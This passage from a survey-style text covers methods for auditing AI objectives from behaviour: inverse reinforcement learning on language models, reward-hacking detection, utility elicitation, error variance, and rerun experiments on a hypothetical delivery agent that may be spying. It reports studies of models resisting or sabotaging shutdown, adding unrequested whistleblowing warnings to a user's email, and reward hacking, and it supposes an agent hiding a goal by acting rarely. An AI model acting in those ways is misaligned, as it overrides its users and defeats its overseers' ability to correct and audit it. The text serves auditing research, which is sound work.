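Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, at least outside their worst case. In that case, the squared error in the reward can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. Their guarantee for small mismatches covers only behaviour that meets the concavity condition introduced earlier.

Hong and colleagues explain this condition informally. As a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less preferred must not become more preferred again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. They consider the condition natural for many kinds of behaviour, but also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

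Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also reject the straight-line distance between parameters as a measure of error. In the near-tie, for example, if the true gap is 0.01 and the observer infers −0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004. This is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest error possible by Skalse and Abate's.

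Which measure is better depends on what the observer plans to do. An auditor who gets the sign of the reward wrong can still predict the agent's next few hundred choices between the same two routes almost as accurately. But if an engineer trains a new system to maximise that reward, the system will always take the wrong route.

### Predicting an agent whose objective is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour in a new environment may be unpredictable even if the observer knows its objective and knows that it makes no errors. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that it is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. They call the agent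 weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision there.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone to that level. Two causal models both match all the original data but predict different results for these patients. Under one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

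The observer can calculate limits on the difference between the two success rates that the system expects. In this example, the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The limits are tighter when the new condition was already common. If 95% of the original patients had been at that level, with the same success rates among them, the difference would be at least 0.425 and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Watching the system in several environments also tightens the limits.

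Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that something about its environment has changed, but nobody specifies how, no past behaviour rules out any decision. They reach a similar conclusion about fairness. An observer can never establish from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes that a person would have done equally well under its decision if they had belonged to a different group.

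These results assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective can't do. If the medical AI pursues a proxy that agrees with a good outcome at least 90% of the time when the outcome is good, the limits widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, they widen to the full range, −1 to 1. An auditor who doesn't know what objective the room serves for the delivery agent faces much the same problem when the building changes.

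### Learning the planner from data

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to make a modest assumption and learn the person's biases from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why choosing a bias by hand is risky. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that they enjoy writing at night, and an AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

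Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a neural network with planning steps built into it. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a planner that minimises the negated reward also behaves the same way in every task, so they add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward in some tasks. The method trains the planner on those tasks, then holds it fixed and searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the others.
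- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The method pushes the learned planner towards optimal planning while it estimates the rewards.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation was much larger than this gain. Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as neural planners improved, and recommended an approach between learning everything and assuming specific biases.

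Assuming that the delivery agent is near-optimal rules out the anti-greedy pair but does little to separate the explanations an auditor would take seriously. An agent that dislikes the room and slips 3% of the time is close to optimal, and one that crosses it to photograph documents may be exactly optimal. Choosing the explanation with fewer errors would therefore, if anything, favour the more sinister one.

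Known rewards are more useful because auditors can assign goals to an AI system, as they might when estimating a bound on its shortfall. If they told the agent to avoid the room above all else and its planner slipped at random on 3% of deliveries, the chance of seeing no crossings in 100 deliveries would be only 4.8%. The earlier caveat still applies, since the agent may not plan the same way for an assigned goal as for its own.

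### Using training and internals

The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe how looking inside the agent could do better. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the four tens. Both rewards lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites.

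If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she was trying to win or lose. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code this way works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's internal values are unnamed, so the auditor has to establish what they represent before drawing any conclusion about the objective.

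The auditor can also use evidence from the training process. If developers rewarded the delivery agent for speed and penalised it for entering the room, an objective of avoiding the room is more likely a priori than one of seeking out documents. This evidence is not decisive, because the agent may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with high reward during training.

### What behaviour can still show

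An auditor may not need to identify the reward. Under the theorem, behaviour alone does not determine the reward, but an auditor could still use it to tell whether an anomaly varies with the stakes or context. That variation is part of the policy, and the theorem assumes that the observer can learn the whole policy.

Suppose the agent stops crossing once it learns that the documents are gone, and starts again once it learns that they are back. Under the indifferent pair, this is part of a fixed list of responses. Under the greedy pair, the agent wants to cross when the documents are there, and under the anti-greedy pair, it consistently fails to avoid crossing then. Watching the agent can't determine which pair is right, but in all three, crossing depends on the documents in the same way, so they predict the same crossings. The auditor can therefore collect evidence that the crossings are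 deliberate without first separating the reward from the planner.

Emptying the room may not be enough to show this, because a fault can also depend on context. For example, a scanner in the room might interfere with the agent's navigation whenever someone is copying documents. An experimenter could leave the scanner and documents in place, disable the agent's camera, and make sure the agent knows the camera is disabled. This would stop an agent that wants photographs but would not affect the interference.

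The auditor gives up knowing how the agent would behave with the same reward and a better planner. If developers upgraded the delivery agent to plan perfectly, the sensible pair predicts that it would take route B every time, the greedy pair that it would repeat all 100 choices, including the three crossings, and the anti-greedy pair that it would reverse every choice and cross the room 97 times. The indifferent pair makes no prediction. All four pairs fit the present agent's behaviour perfectly, so the auditor would have to observe the agent again after an upgrade.

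## Recovering the objectives of language models

If the delivery agent runs on a language model, its auditor can do some things that an observer of people can't. The exponential formula from which language models draw each token includes a temperature, T:

P(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

T sets how random the draw is, and whoever runs the model can usually choose its value. At T = 0 the model always produces the highest-scoring token. Doubling T halves the log-odds between any two tokens, so if the agent names its route in a single token and picks B 97% of the time at T = 1, it will pick B about 85% of the time at T = 2. People's choices also contain randomness, but nobody can adjust it by a known amount.

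The auditor can also put the agent back in exactly the same situation many times. A language model with no record of its earlier answers starts afresh each time, whereas a person would remember them. With a thousand replays of one delivery, the auditor could estimate a 3% crossing rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Language models are also harder to observe because the wording of a request, or the order of its options, can push their answers in the same direction every time. Boltzmann choice and trembles treat each departure as an independent draw, so the departures average out over a long record. The effect of wording doesn't average out if every question uses the same wording, and repeating the question only measures the distorted answer more precisely.

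### Rewards inferred from a tuned model's outputs

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied a maximum-margin method to language models whose training reward they already knew. They trained two small Pythia research models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually tunes a language model on a reward fitted to people's comparisons. Here a toxicity classifier replaced the human judgements, and less toxic text earned a higher reward.

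The inferred reward is a linear function of the numbers that the original network computes for a text. The method learns it from pairs, each with a non-toxic output from the tuned model and a toxic output from the original. If x is the first output's reward minus the second's, the loss is

−x, if x > 0

−2x, if x < 0

A pair that the reward ranks the wrong way therefore counts twice as much as a pair it ranks correctly. On the delivery record, the loss for a positive gap g in favour of B would be −97g + 6g, or −91g, so g would grow until a cap on the size of the weights stopped it. The preference for B would disappear once crossings made up a third of the record. In their main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues used a factor of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. With a factor of 10 and the loss otherwise unchanged, the preference would disappear at 1 crossing in 11.

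On 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the inferred reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. These scores are good, but the researchers never counted the tuned model's toxic outputs as examples of its behaviour, though it produced many. On one standard set of prompts, RLHF reduced the larger model's probability of toxic output only from 23.65% to 22.16%. Because the researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity first, the inferred reward could have separated toxic from non-toxic text even if the training had changed nothing.

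The method also did not identify a single reward. Joselowitz and colleagues produced 60 rewards for the smaller model, one after each pass of the fitting procedure. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some of these mostly penalised toxic text while others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but an auditor cannot tell which one the model has learned.

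### A distribution over objectives

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL to language models to infer a distribution over rewards. They studied models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, again tuned against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they generated one completion from the tuned model and one from the original, and treated the pair as a Bradley-Terry comparison that the tuned model's completion had won. If the tuned model's completion is the more toxic one, the method counts this as noise.

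They also tested the method on models tuned for helpfulness. The inferred reward was higher for the tuned model's completion in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, so more than a quarter of the pairs went against the inferred objective. Sampling randomness probably explains some of these, but others may reflect an objective that a linear reward can't represent, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish between the two.

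Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. They interpret a narrowing distribution as falling ambiguity, and a widening one as a warning that the evidence conflicts or that the reward is misspecified. The warning can't work as intended. Each comparison adds

α² · (feature difference)² · P(1 − P)

to the precision of a reward weight, which is one divided by its variance. Here α is a fixed Boltzmann coefficient and P is the predicted probability of the observed preference, and the method averages P(1 − P) over the current distribution. This amount is never negative, even when the comparison contradicts all the earlier ones. Once the fit has converged, the distribution can only narrow.

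The width of the distribution can mislead an auditor who is looking for conflict, as the delivery record shows. With no prior information, the record of 97 B's and 3 A's gives the value gap a standard error of 0.59, while a record of 50 of each gives 0.20, so the more divided record produces the narrower distribution. The auditor would do better to check how far the estimate moves between rounds, compared with the uncertainty after the earlier round.

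The uncertainty can also be used to flag unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a text's distance from the training data. With a linear reward, this variance is a weighted sum of the squared features, so it grows with distance almost by construction. An auditor can use it to identify strange inputs, but not to identify an ordinary-looking input on which the model pursued a different objective.

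A stronger test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. Training on the first round's reward produced incoherent text that avoided toxic words but lost the topic. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. So the extra data did improve the inferred reward, though the narrowing distribution alone wasn't enough to establish this.

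### What tuning changed

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used inverse reinforcement learning to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without producing better output, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. They tuned the open model Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. They then trained a separate network to distinguish one response by the tuned model from four by the original, all to the same prompt. The network's score is the inferred reward.

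This works because, under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy satisfies

R(y) = τ · ln(P_tuned(y) / P_original(y)) + constant

where τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original. If tuning raises the probability of a response from 1% to 3%, the inferred reward for that response is 1.10τ higher than for a response whose probability stayed the same.

The formula also implies that a method that compares a tuned model with its predecessor can't detect an objective the model learned before tuning. If the delivery agent crossed the restricted room on 3% of deliveries both before and after tuning, both routes would have the same inferred reward, because tuning changed neither probability.

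The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards agreed on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. The researchers aim only to find a reward that explains how the behaviour changed, and don't claim to recover the exact training reward.

To find hacked outputs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large set. They calculate how much each feature adds to the inferred reward, and select the features that add an unusually large amount on known examples of hacking. The combined contribution of these features ranked a random hacked output above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward model's score.

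This method treats the anomalous outputs as evidence rather than noise. But someone has to find and label about 100 to 500 of them first, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the form of hacking. An auditor with three unexplained crossings has too few examples and no labels for them.

### Following unexplained rewards through training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for unexplained behaviour without needing labelled examples. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Unlike the methods above, it also needs the reward that each output received. It describes the reward in plain language, building up a list of objectives:

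1. Score the outputs on the objectives found so far, and predict the reward from those scores.
2. Find the prompts with the largest prediction errors, averaged over all the checkpoints.
3. Ask a language model to describe how the responses to those prompts changed during training.
4. Keep the description that most reduces the errors, provided that other language models can score it consistently and that the average score follows a smooth trend.

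The averaging in the second step is meant to guard against isolated outliers. A fault at one checkpoint would have little influence, but behaviour that recurs on the same few prompts could be noticed if the method happened to sample those prompts and the behaviour affected the reward. If a model did something odd and the reward model gave it an ordinary score, there would be no error to explain.

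Chen and colleagues tested the list by training a new model on it and measuring the true reward the new model earned as a percentage of what the original tuned model earned. With Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, the models trained on Obj-Disco's lists consistently earned more than 90%.

In a case study, the reward model was supposed to promote helpfulness, but Obj-Disco found that it also encouraged greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. In a typical run, this objective had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice. Leaving it out might hardly affect the fit, so a set of objectives could score highly without it.

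Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, with a 95% interval from 42.3% to 75.4%. Asking a language model to suggest objectives from a random sample never found one, although in other experiments this approach sometimes came close to Obj-Disco's fit. If the runs were independent, three in a row would all miss about 7% of the time. An auditor should therefore run the search several times, and shouldn't be reassured by a single list that contains no misaligned objective.

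### Fitting a model of human trade-offs

The methods so far learn their features or descriptions from data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead start from a theory of why people are polite. In a typical question, a speaker privately gives a friend's cake a certain number of stars out of five, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The speaker's utility for phrase u is

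U(u) = w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · appearance

Appearance is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The model chooses phrases by Boltzmann choice. Murthy and colleagues estimate the Boltzmann coefficient along with the weights, so a phrase that none of the three motives explains makes the choices look more random. If a language model picked phrases for some fourth reason, that could also distort the three weights.

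They studied models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with open models at successive stages of training, and shuffled the order of the phrases for every question. On held-out answers from the commercial models, the fitted weights gave a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are an easy baseline to beat.

Nobody knows the models' true weights, so the most persuasive check was to assign the models goals. Prompting them to be informative raised the fitted weight on information. Prompting them to make someone feel good lowered that weight and moved the balance they projected towards kindness. The method can therefore detect a change of goal within its three categories. Murthy and colleagues caution that these categories come from studies of people and may not be the best description of a language model.

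### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required them to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Because these make 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

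P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and their variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better one 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 25, this falls to 58%. The method can therefore treat inconsistent answers as noise, by fitting larger variances, and still estimate a large difference in utility.

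Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. When the largest models could answer in their own words, they also named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

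The most striking results were exchange rates, such as Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. They fitted the utility of N lives in each country as a·ln N + b, then found the quantities with equal utility. The logarithm makes the exchange rate sensitive to small errors. If a is 0.5 for two countries and b is 1.15 higher for one, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1. If wording shifted the difference in b by up to 0.5 in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 1 to 27 to 1.

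### Preferences that come from the question

A model might choose an option partly because it comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. The table shows how often a model would choose X over Y, where the value gap is X's advantage in log-odds.

| Value gap | Order effect | X listed first | X listed second | Average |
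|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% |

Combining the orders prevents position from creating a false preference, but it makes a real one look weaker. An average of 55% corresponds to a gap of only 0.21, when the correct gap is 0.5. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would give the correct gap if the order effect is the same for every pair. The average also hides the difference between the models in the first two rows. One answers at random and the other mostly picks whatever comes first, but a random-utility fit would treat both as indifferent.

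Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove the effect of how each outcome is described. Suppose a model is indifferent among all 500 outcomes and, when forced to choose, picks the one with the shorter description. Apart from ties, its answers would contain no cycles, and a utility function would fit them perfectly. So coherence rules out random answers, but it doesn't show that the model cares about the outcomes.

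Mazeika and colleagues checked for this kind of problem. They varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities they inferred for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. This counts against description length, or any other single superficial cue, fully explaining the inferred utilities.

But two wordings can correlate highly across a varied list and still rank similar outcomes differently. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two wordings would then correlate at 0.92, yet two outcomes whose utilities differ by 0.3 would appear in the wrong order under about 24% of wordings. The robustness checks therefore give much stronger support to the claim that GPT-4o ranks an asteroid impact below a kayak than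 to a precise exchange rate between countries.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that answer format has large effects on how language models respond to opinion surveys. They gave five leading models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the order of the answer scale or whether the model replied with a number or the full text. They set the temperature to zero, so ordinary sampling randomness can't explain the differences. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Someone comparing a model's values with those of different countries could easily mistake an effect of the answer format for a cultural leaning.

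These surveys measure opinions rather than utilities, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. A separate case study by Khan and colleagues does, reporting that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* that they tested don't replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. If a model gives the same answer every time, a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight inclination or an arbitrary habit.

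Allowing indifference also has a weakness, because developers may have trained a model to decline such comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright. A neutral answer could then be a trained response, and little evidence of what the model would do if it had to allocate something. Still, a preference that disappears when the model gets a third option is poor evidence of an objective strong enough to explain its behaviour elsewhere.

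An auditor who asks the delivery agent about the two routes should vary the wording and the order of the routes, and record which version produced each answer. If the agent chooses route A only when the instructions list it first, the crossings depend on the format of the instructions. Averaging over the versions would hide that pattern and leave a 3% rate that looks random.

### What a good fit shows

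Most of these IRL experiments judge success by whether the inferred reward predicts a model's outputs or can train another model to behave similarly. Neither result shows that the inferred objective causes the behaviour. Beigi and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward. The model trained with direct preference optimisation had a win rate of 49.6% against the original tuned model, slightly closer to parity (50%) than the 48.1% for the model trained on their inferred reward. A method can therefore reproduce the behaviour very closely without first inferring a separate objective.

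Knowing the training reward doesn't establish the model's objective either. A model rewarded for avoiding toxic text might have learned to avoid swear words instead. If nearly all the toxic text in the data contained swear words, rewards based on toxicity and on swearing would predict almost the same outputs. Joselowitz and colleagues added and removed toxic words and found that their better inferred rewards responded sensibly, but this tested those rewards rather than the language models.

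To tell the two objectives apart, an auditor needs cases that they score differently, such as a politely worded threat and a friendly remark containing a swear word. Suppose tuning left the probability of the threat at 2% but cut that of the friendly remark from 2% to 0.5%. That would suggest the objective was to avoid swearing, even if both rewards had fitted the original data equally well.

Evidence from inside the model could go further. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple functions of a network's internal values, to predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities did. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses that information to choose. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the internal values that carry the information and see whether the model's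 choices changed.

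## Testing whether an AI system's anomaly was deliberate

An auditor who can rerun the delivery agent can do more than reinterpret the 97–3 record. Suppose that on all three days when the agent took route A, the parcel was urgent, a scanner was running in the restricted room, and confidential documents lay open there. None of these was true on any of the other 97 days. The scanner may have interfered with the agent's navigation, or the agent may have thought that urgency took priority over the restriction. It may also have wanted to photograph the documents, or it may have slipped on those three days.

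If the three conditions always occur together, we can separate these explanations by rerunning one of the days with a single change, but not by watching more days. The table gives the expected number of crossings in 30 reruns, assuming slips happen 3% of the time and any other cause produces a crossing every time.

| Change | Slip | Interference | Urgency | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
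| Scanner off | about 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Documents removed, and the agent knows | about 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Instructions put the restriction above speed | about 1 | 30 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 30 |

The last two columns both describe deliberate crossings, but an auditor would react very differently to an agent that was hurrying than to one that was spying.

### Repeating the same situation

The unchanged rerun shows how far the situation determines the behaviour. If the crossings are slips that occur at a steady 3% rate, 30 reruns will contain none about 40% of the time, and five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Five crossings would therefore make that explanation very implausible. They wouldn't show intent, since a scanner that jams the navigation would produce them too.

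One crossing in 30 suggests that chance plays a part in each decision, but it doesn't quite prove that the crossing was an accident. An agent that wanted the documents might cross only occasionally so that nobody notices a pattern.

The auditor should not count the original crossing, because it was the reason for picking that day. The rerun must also restore everything that could have influenced the agent, including its notes and any messages from other agents.

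Rerunning an episode helps researchers avoid reading too much into a single striking transcript. If an agent does something alarming by chance in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a researcher who runs 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The transcript may look as sinister as one from an agent that does the same thing every time.

### Bias and variance in AI errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated sampling to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

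Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over all questions

At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, its errors have no consistent direction.

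For example, suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model gets it right in 15 of 30 attempts. We can represent each attempt as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance. If all 15 wrong answers are C, bias² and variance are both 0.5, so error-incoherence is 50%. If the wrong answers are split equally among B, C and D, bias² is 0.33 and variance is 0.67, so error-incoherence rises to 67% with no change in accuracy. Hägele and colleagues use KL divergence instead of squared distance for their main multiple-choice results, but report similar patterns with both.

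Textbook versions of this calculation retrain a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 samples per question in most experiments, with a new random seed each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

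Their most consistent finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions. When they split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so the effect isn't only due to hard questions needing more reasoning. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

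Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

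Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E. An auditor could have five copies of the delivery agent vote on each route. If each copy slips independently 3% of the time, a majority will choose route A about once in 3,900 deliveries. If the scanner or the documents cause the crossings, the copies will choose route A together.

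Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the system's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what developers intended. They worry that the second gap could dominate when developers specify the objective badly.

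The finding about reasoning length is good evidence about how models get hard questions wrong, but much weaker evidence about hidden goals, because a particular wrong answer to a science question is unlikely to serve such a goal.

### Which episodes count as the same situation

The result also depends on how the auditor groups the episodes. Score each crossing as 1 and each trip by route B as 0, with 0 as the target. Pooling all 100 deliveries gives an average of 0.03, so

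bias² = 0.03² = 0.0009

variance = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291

Variance makes up 97% of the error, which suggests that the agent has no consistent tendency to enter the room. But if we separate the three days with open documents from the other 97, the agent always enters in the first group and never in the second. Neither group has any variance, so error-incoherence is 0%.

A partly relevant grouping gives an intermediate error-incoherence. If all three crossings fell among 20 Monday deliveries and the auditor groups by weekday, the crossing rate on Mondays is 15% and error-incoherence is 85%. In general, when one group contains all the errors and the agent makes them there at rate p, error-incoherence is 1 − p. Pooling all the deliveries makes p small for any rare act, so the act looks random whatever caused it.

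Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because each question is its own group. But Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in their multiple-choice prompts, so if one of those examples reliably triggered a wrong answer, the resulting errors would count as variance. No two days in a delivery log are identical, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter, and that is close to deciding what caused the crossings.

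### Objections to the variance measure

Critics objected that error-incoherence, being a share, does not measure absolute risk. An agent that crosses the room three times in 10,000 deliveries has a higher error-incoherence than one that crosses three times in 100, and neither figure includes the harm done by a crossing. Hägele and colleagues replied that they wanted to separate the type of error from its frequency, and they say so in their revised summary. One of them added that inconsistent errors are still safer, because a system that changes its aim between runs is less likely to make steady progress towards a bad outcome. This is reasonable for harms that need sustained effort, but some harms may take only one act, such as a spy taking a photograph.

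Another objection was that the analysis assumes that no model hides its goal. The researchers replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. That is true if the model acts on its goal in the questions they measure. If it behaves well on all of them, the hidden goal adds no bias, and if it acts on the goal only under a rare trigger that the researchers haven't separated out, the goal adds mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

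Variance also lumps together different kinds of failure. A model may forget an early instruction, neglect to look something up, or weigh two considerations differently from one attempt to the next. One critic proposed repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision, since an error that then disappears was probably a lapse of attention. The researchers accepted that they had studied only one kind of coherence, whether errors agree across separate attempts, and not whether the errors within one attempt fit together. An agent that competently pursued a different scheme on each attempt would have high variance even though all its acts were deliberate.

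Randomness can be the best strategy. If guards learn from past break-ins, an intruder should vary the timing, but the variance measure would count that variation as incoherence.

### Changing what the act achieves

Varying an act's consequences is a more direct test of whether the act is deliberate. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal. It picked up a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and in 17% of runs when the door was removed, which made the key useless.

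The drop from 100% to 17% is strong evidence that the agent usually collects the key in order to open the door. The remaining 17% is harder to explain. In the grid without a door, 75% of the agent's inefficient moves went towards the key, so they weren't random. The agent may have assumed that keys are generally worth collecting. An auditor who saw only the grid without a door might have concluded that the agent had a secret interest in keys.

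In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson studied an act with several possible motives. They asked Kimi K2.5, another open model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. A legal file revealed that the company's main client used the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, an act they call whistleblowing.

Replacing the surveillance material with mundane content reduced the rate to 0%, so the model was responding to what it had read. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Only removing several motives together brought it close to zero, at around 3%.

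Some influences were visible only after stronger ones had been removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original version, but it lowered the rate once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other motives. The same could happen with the delivery agent. If an urgent parcel and open documents are each enough to make it cross, removing only one will leave all 30 crossings in place, and an auditor who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

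Changing one feature of a test can also change others, making it hard to tell which one affected the behaviour. Kimi K2.5 gave the warning in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters, since a model concerned only with ethics should disclose more evenly. But a board, unlike a reporter, is also entitled to read an internal legal file, so the experiment shows that the recipient matters but doesn't fully establish why.

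### Removing an ambiguity in the instructions

Some apparent misbehaviour comes from unclear priorities. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had found that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism that would interrupt their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers re-examined this behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request a series of maths problems and then submit all the answers. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut down the machine. The model counted as complying if it immediately requested another problem.

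| Instructions | Compliance in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The model complied in 7% of episodes. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including attempts to submit early or save results, so the model didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%. The third version of the instructions also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

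With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes. All three models complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the task. However, a model that resists in 0.3% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 episodes.

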